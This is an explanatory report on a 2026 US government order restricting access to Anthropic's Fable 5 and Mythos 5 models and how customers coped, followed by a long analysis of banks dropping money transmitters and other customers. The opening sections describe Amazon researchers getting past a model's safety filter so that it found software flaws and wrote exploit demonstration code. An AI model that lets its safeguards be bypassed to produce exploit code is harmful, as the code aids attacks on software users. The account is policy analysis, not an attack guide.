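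The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs Anthropic's models in its cloud. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler did not produce the evaluation, and said another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for assessing models.

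Anthropic gave a much milder account. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable.

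Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar view after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. Stamos, now at the AI security company Corridor, organised an open letter from security experts asking the government to reverse the order. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), he accepted that Mythos was probably the best model for finding software flaws. Its real advantage was that it could search a huge body of code for hours and then build a complete attack. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do that; it had bypassed a filter that GPT-5.5 did not have.

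Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its comparison is specific and other researchers could repeat it. The government has published nothing comparable in reply. If Anthropic and Stamos are right, the order did little to keep the demonstrated ability from foreign attackers, who could get it from a Chinese model. Officials may still have reasonably worried that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a bigger one, since the underlying model was the same as Mythos 5. But a nationality rule was an odd remedy for that problem, because an American criminal could use the same gap.

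Some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that spring, after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and the two were in court over it. Stamos said officials may have overreacted to something they didn't fully understand or, less charitably, may have wanted to punish the company. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a wish to punish Anthropic, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

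### What business customers lost

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion told the court that it had "instantaneously" lost the tool central to its development and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that a company in such a fast-moving field could not catch up after this loss.

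These are a plaintiff's claims, and a company asking a court to suspend an order has a strong incentive to call the harm irreparable. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. Losing Fable 5 probably disrupted its engineers' work, but it is hard to see how the company could have come to depend on the model for its survival so quickly.

Customers abroad lost access partway through their work. The British government's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when its access ended, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In a post quoted by CXM (2026), the British MP Alistair Carns wrote that companies had been testing the technology and hospitals had been piloting it, but he did not name them.

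There is less evidence of what businesses did next. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that called the two models, redirect it to another model and keep a record of the change. It added that a replacement might need its own review, because a company may have promised its clients to handle data in a certain way or to test a model before using it. The firm's advice doesn't show how many companies followed it.

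Stamos thought the timing had prevented worse disruption. If the government had forced Opus 4.8 offline instead, Stamos expected serious failures around the world, because most companies can't switch automatically to a second supplier and haven't tested how their products behave on a weaker model. Stamos also agreed with the security engineer Niels Provos's prediction that companies would start keeping an open-weight model in reserve, which they could run without the developer's permission. Neither gave figures for how many companies had done so.

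### The approved customers

After Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June, the company no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, or to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The listed organisations were American and operate or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access.

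Under the annex, Anthropic no longer had to establish each user's nationality, the problem that had shut everyone out, because the government had approved the employer and accepted its foreign staff. The annex also had the odd effect of bringing back the model with fewer safeguards first, while the version made safer for the public stayed offline. Officials evidently found it easier to trust a short list of known organisations than the filters on a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

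OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models the same day. It had shown the government its plans in advance and, at the government's request, limited initial access to a small group of partners. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) reported more bluntly that the Trump administration had approved roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI had named.

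OpenAI went along with the arrangement because it thought a short preview was the quickest way to a general release. But it objected to the process as a "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the lack of rules and told the Associated Press that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got access.

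A business left off either list might have failed a review, but it was far more likely that no official had ever considered it. It therefore could not conclude that anyone thought it dangerous. Because no criteria were published, it also had no way to learn what evidence would get it admitted.

### The return of the models, and what followed

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable access on those platforms. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. OpenAI had a shorter wait. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration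 had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, which OpenAI set for 9 July.

The government kept the option of limiting access this way again. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked Commerce on 18 June whether it had followed the consultation steps in the 2018 act. Kessler told the House committee in July that an is-informed letter did not require the review by other departments that a licence application gets. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. According to CNBC's sources in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by mid-July officials were also approving the partner lists for the two companies' security programmes. The White House still called participation voluntary.

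Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposed that Congress replace such letters with a review agency and a graded set of remedies. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and monitoring. A moderate increase in the risk of misuse could lead to narrower access and more detailed logs, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. If Anthropic's description of the Amazon finding is accurate, the finding belonged at the bottom of that scale. A repair eventually brought Fable 5 back.

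## Why did banks drop whole groups of customers?

Banks usually had more time to check their money transmitters than Anthropic had to check Fable 5's users, but checking one could easily cost a bank more than it earned from the account.

### What an account is worth to a bank

A bank has a financial reason to keep an account if:

revenue > cost of due diligence + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

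The expected penalty is the chance of being penalized multiplied by the size of the penalty. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 million penalty is an expected cost of $10,000 a year.

Harbour Remit, the invented transmitter in Ohio, sends about $2.4 million a year. Suppose its bank also serves Meridian Transfer, which sends $240 million, and that the same tiny share of each firm's money turns out to be criminal. Meridian is then 100 times as likely to bring the bank a penalty, because it sends 100 times as much. The bank charges each firm 0.5 per cent of what it sends, but the cost of due diligence doesn't rise in proportion. The bank has more shops to visit and more odd payments to look into at Meridian, but for each firm it has only one anti-laundering manual to read and one set of owners to identify.

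| Yearly figures (invented) | Harbour Remit | Meridian Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's revenue | $12,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Cost of due diligence | $9,000 | $150,000 |
| Chance of a $10 million penalty | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected penalty | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Left for the bank | $2,000 | $950,000 |

Then a regulator fines another bank for poor controls. The directors of Harbour Remit's bank now expect any penalty to be $20 million, and they order 50 per cent more due diligence on transmitters. Harbour Remit now costs the bank $13,500 in checks and $2,000 in expected penalties, $3,500 more than it brings in. The bank still makes a profit of $775,000 on Meridian. It closes Harbour Remit's account, although Harbour Remit is as honest as before and as honest as Meridian.

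With the larger penalty alone, the account would still have made $1,000. The cost of the extra checks made it not worth keeping. Some banks gave a similar reason for closing transmitters' accounts, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), testimony to Congress by its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). They cited the high cost of the due diligence they thought necessary to minimise the risk of fines. Even a very unlikely penalty can therefore lead to closures if banks take expensive precautions to avoid it.

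Closing Harbour Remit's account barely reduces the bank's expected penalties, because Meridian accounts for 99 per cent of them. It does save staff time, and refusing all small transmitters saves more. If a proper review costs $5,000 and a good transmitter of this size earns the bank $2,000 a year, the bank needs more than two years to recover the cost of reviewing one. The bank has to pay for that review if it follows FATF's standard of deciding case by case, but it can refuse the whole group at almost no cost.

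Some bankers also worried that their bank could be fined for a violation by a money transmitter's own customer, even after enhanced due diligence, according to GAO's *Banking at the Border, Money Laundering, and “Derisking”* (2018). If they were right, the bank could remove that risk only by closing the transmitter's account.

### How one bank's caution spreads

Harbour Remit's bank probably has no branch in Nairobi, so it sends money there through a correspondent bank, which makes payments on behalf of other banks. Nance and Tsingou explain in *Blame Game* that the smaller bank holds an account with its correspondent, and the two exchange messages that tell the correspondent whom to pay. The correspondent has never met Harbour Remit, but it handles the company's wires and could face a penalty over them. Large banks complained that regulators expected them to know their customers' customers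 as well as their own.

A smaller bank may drop a customer it has no concerns about because the customer makes its correspondent nervous. Suppose the bank earns $400,000 a year from foreign payments for all its clients. If keeping Harbour Remit raises the chance of losing its correspondent by one percentage point, the expected cost is $4,000 a year, twice what the bank originally made from the account. It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because GAO's main survey of banks did not list pressure from a correspondent as a possible reason.

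Supervisors can make banks more cautious by being unclear about what they expect. For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), a report on money transmitters, GAO held eight discussion groups with federal bank examiners. Some said it was unclear how much due diligence they could reasonably expect from a bank with transmitter clients. Their manual mentioned visits and reviews of a transmitter's compliance programme, but its procedures did not explain what these should involve. If examiners don't know how much is enough, a bank can't know either, so it may look at what other banks do. Once several have dropped their transmitters, keeping one starts to look reckless.

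Some customers also cannot prove that they are safe. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) report on the Mexican border describes American distributors who wire money to Mexican farmers for produce. The farmers may withdraw it at once in cash to pay labourers, which looks much like money laundering to anyone who doesn't know the trade. One bank stopped serving used-clothing wholesalers because many of their buyers crossed the border with cash and the bank could not tell where it came from. The wholesalers may well have been honest, but to show it they would have needed evidence of where hundreds of buyers got their cash.

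Losing one account can make the next one harder to get. A bank told GAO that it asked some high-risk businesses for three months of statements from their previous bank. A company that has spent months without an account may not have those statements. One produce dealer needed almost seven months to open a new account after its old one was closed.

However, a bank's exit can be an opportunity for its competitors. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The U.S.-Mexico border is becoming a banking desert* (2018) reported that 1st Bank Yuma, a small regional bank, opened a branch in Nogales, Arizona, as others were leaving. So many businesses needed an account that the bank could be choosy about which ones to accept.

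### Account closures on the Mexican border

GAO did its border study because residents and businesses had complained of losing their accounts. It sent a questionnaire to 406 banks across the United States, including all 115 that operated in 33 counties near the border. The questionnaire covered banks' decisions from 2014 to 2016, and responses came in between July and September 2017. The weighted response rate was 46.5 per cent. GAO also interviewed 19 border banks, held discussion groups in three border towns and built a statistical model of branch closures.

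An estimated 79 per cent of border banks (with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points) had closed at least one account because of money-laundering risk. Away from the border, the figure was 26 per cent for banks with less than $1 billion in assets and 93 per cent for those with $1 billion to $10 billion. A larger bank has more accounts, so it is more likely to have closed at least one.

GAO asked separately about closing accounts and about limiting or refusing accounts for certain types of business. Banks could give several reasons.

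| Reason given by border banks | For closing accounts | For limiting or refusing accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports on the account | 93% | not asked |
| Customer did not provide enough information | 80% | not asked |
| Customer type was outside the bank's risk tolerance | not asked | 88% |
| Customer type attracted closer regulatory oversight | 63% | 80% |
| Risk to the bank's reputation | 68% | 65% |
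| Bank could not manage the risk | 48% | 69% |
| Compliance costs made the customer type unprofitable | 40% | 64% |
| Possible personal liability of compliance staff | 26% | 39% |

Banks mostly said they closed accounts because of something the individual customer had done or failed to do. Regulators and costs mattered more often when banks limited or refused a type of business, which is closer to de-risking.

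Some customers whose accounts were closed for the most common reason may have been honest, though. A bank that files a suspicious activity report does not have to close the account. Some bankers admitted to GAO that they had filed reports to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they found the activity suspicious. Three of the 19 banks GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, which ranged from one to four. At such a bank, a customer could lose an account because of a report filed as a precaution.

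The 80 per cent figure for oversight probably describes only border banks that had limited or refused some type of business, because the question was about those banks. GAO's summary gives it as if it described all border banks. GAO also counted banks that refused a type of business together with banks that only limited it. About 75 per cent of border banks did one or the other to money services businesses, the category that includes transmitters, but the survey doesn't show how many refused all of them. The figure for banks elsewhere was 70 per cent, so the practice was not specific to the border.

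Based on the survey, banks across the country closed an estimated 45,517 business accounts because of money-laundering risk in 2015, out of 34.4 million, or about one in 760. Such closures were rare for businesses in general, but they could still have been common for transmitters, which hold few of those accounts. In the 2019 report, GAO found that 40 of the 86 responding banks with transmitter customers had closed at least one transmitter's account for reasons related to money laundering. GAO did not extend this result to banks in general because so few had such customers.

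The evidence that compliance led banks to close branches is weaker. In GAO's model, a county where banks filed 200 suspicious activity reports per $1 billion of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the following year than a county with no reports. But a high number of reports could reflect a lot of compliance work, a lot of crime, or both. Six of the ten border banks that discussed the matter said compliance had played no part in their decisions to close branches.

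The Federal Reserve objected that GAO had not shown that Fed oversight caused banks to drop customers. GAO agreed that its methods could not prove this, but thought the combined evidence showed that banks' worries about regulators had played a role. That conclusion seems fair, but the study provides much less evidence of how large the role was, because GAO asked only about decisions related to money laundering. A bank that left the remittance business because of new capital rules had no obvious way to report that.

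### HSBC and Operation Choke Point

In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay more than $1.9 billion for violating the Bank Secrecy Act and US sanctions. One border bank told GAO that many banks in the region had stopped serving cross-border businesses because of the case. Another bank stayed out of a border town with a lot of potential business because it feared that a penalty for poor compliance there could shut down the whole bank.

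*Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021) draws on a US Senate investigation to show that HSBC had understaffed its compliance department, failed to review transactions flagged as suspicious and helped clients evade sanctions on Iran. A bank with ordinary controls had little reason to expect a similar penalty. HSBC could also afford the penalty, which the paper puts at only 0.07 per cent of the bank's assets. It was about an eighth of HSBC's 2012 profit of $15.33 billion.

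But a bank deciding whether to keep transmitters will compare a possible penalty with what transmitters pay it, not with its total assets. The bank would need about 158,000 customers like Harbour Remit, each paying $12,000 a year, to bring in $1.9 billion in a year. Even a bank that thinks such a penalty is extremely unlikely may decide that these fees aren't worth the risk.

Operation Choke Point also put pressure on banks. The US Justice Department began it in 2013 to investigate banks and payment processors that handled money for merchants suspected of cheating consumers. Merchants need a bank to take payments from people's accounts, so officials hoped to choke off the fraud by going after the banks. They issued more than 50 subpoenas and relied mainly on a 1989 law on financial fraud, not on the Bank Secrecy Act. In January 2014, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million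 in the first settlement.

The operation became notorious for its effect on legal businesses, especially payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. In 2011 the FDIC had published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk, which included payday lenders and gun sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. Critics in Congress said officials were using the threat of investigation to drive lawful but unpopular industries out of the banking system. The government said it was pursuing fraud. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014, and the Justice Department announced in August 2017 that the operation was over.

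Even without an order, a bank could see from such a list which customers might lead to a subpoena, and dropping them was cheaper than hiring lawyers. This makes it hard to tell how far officials caused the closures. From January 2015, FDIC examiners had to record any case in which they recommended or required that a bank close an account, and a regional director had to approve it in writing. FDIC officials told GAO that examiners had recorded no such cases by December 2017. Formal instructions were therefore rare or non-existent in those years, but the records don't cover the height of the operation or informal hints. One border bank told GAO that it felt pressure to close accounts because of its examiners' specific concerns.

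### The case against the simple story

By the mid-2010s, many bankers, journalists and charities said that money-laundering rules had gone too far and were forcing banks to drop customers. Mark Nance and Eleni Tsingou, who study the politics of finance, have challenged this account, first in work with Stephen Kay of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Nance and colleagues accept that de-risking happened, but doubt that money-laundering rules were its main cause or that it did as much damage as people had predicted.

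Much of the evidence concerns correspondent banks. Between January 2011 and December 2019, the number of active correspondents fell by 22 per cent, according to data from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. But the number of payment messages rose by about 45 per cent, and the total value of the payments by about 22 per cent. The Caribbean, however, lost a third of its direct links to other countries, and the value of payments fell in just over a third of the 228 jurisdictions.

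Nance and colleagues also point out that the decline had begun by 2011, before the largest penalties. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) traced it to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Afterwards, global banks became more wary of risk and concentrated on their main markets, and regulators made them hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly. Correspondent banking became less attractive. New payment companies were also competing for some of the same customers.

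Many of the large penalties on banks were for repeated breaches of sanctions rather than of money-laundering or terrorist-financing rules. The IMF calculated in 2016 that violations of those rules made up only 16 per cent of banks' total misconduct costs.

Nance and Tsingou suggest that large banks had a motive for blaming the rules for dropping customers. The banks could not credibly threaten to leave the US market, but their threat to cut off banks in poorer countries was credible, and it worried governments enough to make them reconsider the rules. In a World Bank survey, large international banks blamed money-laundering concerns far more often than local banks or national authorities did.

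In the later chapter, Nance and Tsingou concede that banks may have reacted before the penalties appeared in the record, because investigations and rumours of fines start well before a public announcement. They also concede that money-laundering violations account for a larger share of the fines in newer data for 2000 to 2021.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The argument from timing is stronger for correspondent banks than for money transmitters. In March 2005, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators acknowledged in a joint statement that money services businesses were losing their accounts because of concerns about regulatory scrutiny, risk and the cost of maintaining the accounts. The financial crisis began more than two years later, so it cannot have started those closures, though it may have made them more common.

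The rise in payments doesn't reveal much about why banks cut the relationships either, though it is good evidence against predictions of a general collapse. In the worked example, the bank drops Harbour Remit and keeps Meridian. If correspondent banks did the same with their small and large clients, the number of relationships would fall while most of the money kept moving. This would happen whether the banks were reacting to money-laundering rules, capital rules or low profits.

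Harbour Remit's bank has to screen the same foreign wires for both sanctions violations and money laundering, and could face a penalty for either, so the distinction matters less to the bank than to a government deciding which rules to change. If sanctions cases frightened banks into closing accounts, looser money-laundering rules might not help much, but fear of punishment would still be part of the explanation.

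Low revenue is not enough to explain the pattern, and banks evidently had a bigger concern about money transmitters. Restaurants and used-car dealers are often small customers too, and GAO classed them as high-risk because they handle a lot of cash. Yet only 14 per cent of border banks limited or refused accounts for such businesses, compared with 75 per cent for money services businesses.

The two explanations overlap, because expensive checks also make an account unprofitable. The World Bank studied eight countries in depth and concluded in 2018 that correspondent banks had left because of both profitability and money-laundering concerns. Before Harbour Remit's bank became worried about risk, it made a profit of only $2,000 a year on the account. A new capital rule that added $2,500 to the account's cost would have ended it, just as the extra due diligence did.

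There is good evidence that compliance costs and the fear of penalties contributed to banks closing money transmitters' accounts, but there is no reliable estimate of how many accounts would have stayed open otherwise. Researchers could get closer to an estimate by checking whether banks closed more accounts after a fine than similar banks that had not been fined. Nance and colleagues knew of no public database of US bank fines that would make this easy.

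## Where did the dropped bank customers go?

Many customers that lost a bank account opened another elsewhere. Some money transmitters carried on without a bank by moving cash, using personal accounts or sending money through other transmitters. Other businesses lost a banking service and did less business. There is evidence for all three outcomes, but much less on whether the money became harder to monitor, and the main studies did not measure whether crime rose.

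FATF warned that account closures could push money into less regulated channels. For a closure to do that damage, the customer must first lose banking altogether, because a money transmitter that finds another bank within a month is still inside the system. The customer must then move its business to another channel instead of shutting down. Supervisors must see less of the money there than they did at the bank, and criminals must take advantage of that. Strong evidence that one of these steps happened is little evidence that the next one did.

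### What money transmitters told the World Bank

The World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) gives the results of an online survey run in the G20 countries from May to August 2015. The respondents were 82 money transmitters, 25 banks and 13 governments.

A transmitter's agents are the shops, often grocers or petrol stations, that take in and pay out cash for it. Of the 82 transmitters, 23 (28 per cent) reported that neither they nor their agents had access to banking services. Another 14 still had an account but had agents without one.

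Of the 23 transmitters without access, 17 (74 per cent) were still operating through other money transmitters, personal bank accounts, or cash management companies and cash shipments. The other six could not operate regularly. The World Bank did not report how many transmitters used each method.

Some of these channels were probably regulated too. Of the 82 transmitters, 75 said they held a licence or registration where they operated, and only one admitted to operating without one it needed. A dropped transmitter that sent its money through a company like these would have moved from one supervised business to another. Cash carried in a van or suitcase leaves the fewest records. A personal account is still held at a bank, but the bank will misjudge the activity if it thinks the customer is a private individual.

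Losing an account did not always mean losing access to banks. In 2014, banks closed or restricted at least one account at 45 of the transmitters, up from 24 in 2010. Sixteen of the 45 did not manage to open a new account that year, but the other 29 did. But by the time of the survey, banks had told 38 transmitters that further closures were coming, in most cases within three months.

Large transmitters were no less likely than small ones to lose a bank account. Nine of the 15 with more than 500,000 customers a year lost at least one in 2014, compared with 19 of the 37 with fewer than 50,000. But large companies have more accounts to lose, and the survey doesn't show which size of company was more likely to lose its last one. The figures therefore may not contradict the example of Harbour Remit and Meridian, in which the bank dropped the small transmitter and kept the large one.

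The transmitters also passed on the explanations their banks had given them. The two most common, with 23 mentions each, were that banks did not want transmitters' names in their systems for fear of attracting supervisors' attention, and that examiners had told the banks to stop serving all transmitters. Next came reputation (22), a judgement that the risks outweighed the revenue (20) and pressure from correspondent banks (15). The banks that answered the survey mostly cited the balance of risk and revenue, and pressure from correspondents. The World Bank heard the claim about examiners third-hand, and a bank may find it easier to blame a regulator than to tell clients that their accounts earn too little.

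### How far the survey can be trusted

The survey is good evidence that these moves happened but weak evidence of how common they were. The World Bank counted 501 contacts at money transmitters. Of these, 191 were in Mexico, where two replied, and 65 were in Indonesia, where none did. The United States had 31 listed contacts but 34 replies, because American companies could also answer through an open link. A company operating in several countries could answer once for each, so the 82 answers may come from fewer than 82 companies.

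Some transmitters took part after their trade association prompted them, and one that had just lost its account had more reason to respond than one whose account was secure. This would make the 28 per cent figure too high. But transmitters that had already gone out of business were unlikely to respond, and they may have been the worst affected.

The question was whether a company lacked "complete access to a bank account", and the World Bank took a yes to mean that the company could no longer use banking services. This adds to the doubt, because a transmitter with one restricted account might also have said yes.

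The banks' answers are even weaker evidence. Only 25 of the 3,000 invited banks replied, and the World Bank does not regard their answers as statistically valid.

### Cash within the United States and cash to Somalia

GAO's *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018) interviewed 12 money transmitters that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia. All 12 said that they or their agents had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years, though a company with many agents could say this after a single closure. More strikingly, nine said they moved cash by courier or armoured truck.

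Some of this cash went only as far as a bank. A grocer who acts as a transmitter's agent might normally pay the day's takings into the shop's account, and the transmitter would collect the money by bank transfer. If the grocer's bank closes that account, the transmitter can send a truck to collect the notes and deposit them in its own account. The money then leaves the country by wire as before.

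Moving cash by truck is expensive. One Haitian transmitter said that getting money from its agents to its main bank account used to cost about $15,000 a month and now cost about $90,000. A truck is only worthwhile for an agent with a lot of customers, and some of the larger transmitters had stopped working with agents that lost their accounts. Some cash was also shipped because banks had raised their fees so much that a truck was cheaper.

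Transfers to Somalia were different, because some transmitters carried cash out of the United States. All four Somali transmitters in the study used channels outside the banks, and two had lost every corporate account they had. Treasury officials knew about the cash and told GAO that taking it abroad was risky but not unlawful. They also thought that other countries did not share Somalia's problems. Somalia had gone about 20 years without a functioning government, its financial system was exceptionally weak, and the threat of terrorist financing was high.

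The clearest evidence of money leaving the banks therefore comes from a very small part of the market. Oxfam estimated that Somalia received $215 million from the United States in 2015, about 0.3 per cent of the $67 billion that the World Bank estimates people in the US sent abroad in 2016. GAO chose its four countries because they were fragile and received large remittances from the US for the size of their economies, so they are a poor guide to transfers to countries such as Mexico.

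For these countries, however, GAO's interviews covered much of the market. GAO approached the 18 transmitters that handled roughly 80 per cent or more of transfers to each country, and interviewed 12 of them. Its survey of banks also provided some confirmation. Of the 193 banks that answered, seven had served transmitters sending money to at least one of the four countries between 2014 and 2016, and three of those seven had closed at least one such account.

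### Did less money arrive?

Treasury officials told GAO that they saw no evidence of falling remittance volumes or rising prices. The World Bank estimated that money sent from the United States to Haiti, Liberia and Nepal generally increased between 2010 and 2015. GAO also interviewed six small groups of people who sent money to those countries or Somalia. They were mostly satisfied with their transmitters, though some who sent money to Somalia disliked having to pay in cash. Most of the transmitters said they had raised their fees only slightly or not at all, and some had accepted lower profits.

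The World Bank found that the cost of sending money had risen over the previous year on 64 per cent of the routes it tracked from the UK, including the one to Somalia, and on half of those from Australia. It considered this evidence inconclusive, because prices also fluctuate in countries where money transmitters have no trouble with banks.

The Treasury's evidence is reassuring about the families who depend on remittances, but it does not show that the money stayed in the banks. The total would not have fallen if dropped transmitters had all found other channels that worked, such as couriers carrying cash to Mogadishu. The World Bank does not separate bank transfers from other channels in its estimates, and it publishes none for Somalia, where the shift away from banks was clearest.

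Recorded remittances can also rise because people switch from informal to formal channels. Dinarte Diaz, Jaume and colleagues studied Mexico early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when formal remittances jumped despite the economic collapse. The increase was larger in places that had relied more on informal channels, such as those near a border crossing, and households there opened more bank accounts. So at least part of the growth was money that would previously have arrived unrecorded. A similar shift in the 2010s could have hidden a smaller move into informal channels by transmitters that lost their banks, so we can't rule out such a move from the totals alone.

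The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the Treasury could not measure how far money transmitters had moved away from banks. Banks report the remittances they send for their own customers but leave out those they send for money transmitters. People who take large amounts of cash out of the country have to report it, but the Treasury cannot tell from the reports which cash is remittances. GAO recommended that the Treasury assess how the shift affected its ability to monitor financial crime.

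### Companies that switched banks

Researchers can compare dropped customers with similar companies whose banks did not pull out to estimate what would have happened if the dropped customers had kept their accounts. Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Defunding Controversial Industries* for Operation Choke Point, the US Justice Department's investigation of banks that handled money for suspect merchants.

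The researchers used confidential Federal Reserve records of loans above $1 million from banks with at least $50 billion in assets, covering mid-2012 to mid-2016. The records included 5,670 companies in industries on the FDIC's list of higher-risk merchants, such as sellers of guns and tobacco. Officials pressured only some banks, and at different times, so the researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences. They compared companies, before and after their banks came under pressure, with companies of similar size in the same industry and state.

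| Outcome for companies in the listed industries | Change after officials targeted a bank |
|---|---|
| Credit from targeted banks | Down 4.6% |
| Credit from targeted banks to small and medium-sized companies | Down 9.5% |
| Chance of losing a targeted bank as a lender | Up 4.5 percentage points |
| Chance of losing another bank as a lender | Down 4.2 percentage points |
| Chance of gaining a new lender | Up 3.4 percentage points |
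| Total credit from all banks in the data | No significant change |
| Profitability and investment | No significant change |

The three changes in the chance of losing or gaining a lender apply to a company that had previously borrowed only from targeted banks. The normal chance of losing a lender was 4.8 per cent a quarter, so the effect was large. But these companies kept their other lenders and found new ones, almost always banks that officials had not targeted. Billy Xu, one of the researchers, said in a University of Rochester summary that when one bank gives up business, another "steps in and takes advantage of that".

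Small companies did worse than large ones, and small companies with heavy debts lost a modest amount of credit overall. Small and medium-sized companies in general had to accept shorter loans and pledge collateral more often, though they could usually borrow as much as before.

This kind of displacement does little harm to oversight, because the customer moves from one supervised bank to another. In this case, the move depended on other banks being willing to lend, and Sachdeva and colleagues say it is unclear what would have happened if officials had targeted every bank. They contrast their result with Green and Vallee's 2024 study, which found that coal companies could not fully replace their credit when banks withdrew.

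The findings may not apply to money transmitters, because the researchers excluded them, along with payday lenders and other financial companies. They also studied loans of more than $1 million, so a gun shop that lost only its current account or its card payments would not appear in the results.

The Justice Department's list of targeted banks is redacted, so the researchers had to work out which banks were on it, mainly from an expert's testimony in a lawsuit involving payday lenders. If they mistook some targeted banks for untouched ones, their estimates would tend to understate the operation's effects. They cannot have been badly wrong, though, since the banks they identified as targeted did cut lending to the listed industries and not to comparable ones.

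### Exporters that could not replace a lost service

Exporters in emerging Europe had much more trouble replacing lost banking services. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) covers companies in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. Local banks depend on correspondent banks abroad to receive payments for exports and to provide letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees that the seller will be paid. When a correspondent left, the exporter still had its local bank, but that bank could do less for it.

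The researchers surveyed local banks to find out which had lost correspondents, and mapped the banks' branches. They then compared exporters in towns where at least one branch had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where none had. In the year of the loss, exporters in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export. After two years, their export sales were 53 per cent lower than the comparison group's.

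Some of these companies eventually sold more at home, but not enough to replace the lost exports. Their total sales fell, and they cut staff by 3.3 per cent within a year and by 11.8 per cent after four years, compared with similar companies.

A later version of the study matched each exporter to its main bank. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, reports the results. When a company's main bank lost a correspondent, the company became 5.2 percentage points less likely to export in the short term and 19.8 points less likely after four years. By then, its export revenue was 57 per cent lower than that of similar companies. Small and young companies suffered most, because they found it hardest to switch banks. The journal version of *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, also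 reports that some companies closed.

These effects are surprisingly large for the loss of as little as one correspondent. Under one of the 2023 draft's two statistical methods, affected exporters were doing slightly better than the comparison group beforehand, so the groups were not perfectly matched. But that small difference would not explain a fall this large, and the draft found similar results whether it matched companies by town or by bank. The direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size, especially for the later years, when there were fewer companies to compare.

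Most of this lost trade does not seem to have moved into hidden channels, because exporters also laid off staff. A company that was secretly selling as much as before would have had little reason to do that. The researchers may still have counted some sales as lost when exporters had taken cash and kept those sales out of their accounts.

### Where local banks found new correspondents

The local banks did find some new partners. According to ZEW's *Withdrawal of Correspondent Banks Slows Down European Emerging Markets*, American and German banks fell from 75 per cent of the correspondents in its survey in 2013 to 54 per cent in 2019, while Russian and Austrian banks in particular became more common.

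The falling share does not show how many lost correspondents the local banks replaced. Suppose local banks had 100 correspondents in 2013, of which 75 were American or German. If 46 of those 75 left and nobody replaced them, 29 of the remaining 54 correspondents would be American or German, which is also 54 per cent. The share would be the same if banks from other countries had taken over many of the relationships. The continuing fall in exports suggests that any replacement was incomplete.

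Moving to a Russian or Austrian correspondent bank could also change which authorities can see a payment. But the payment might still pass through an American bank later, particularly if it is in dollars, so a new correspondent does not necessarily mean less oversight.

### Why some customers could switch and others could not

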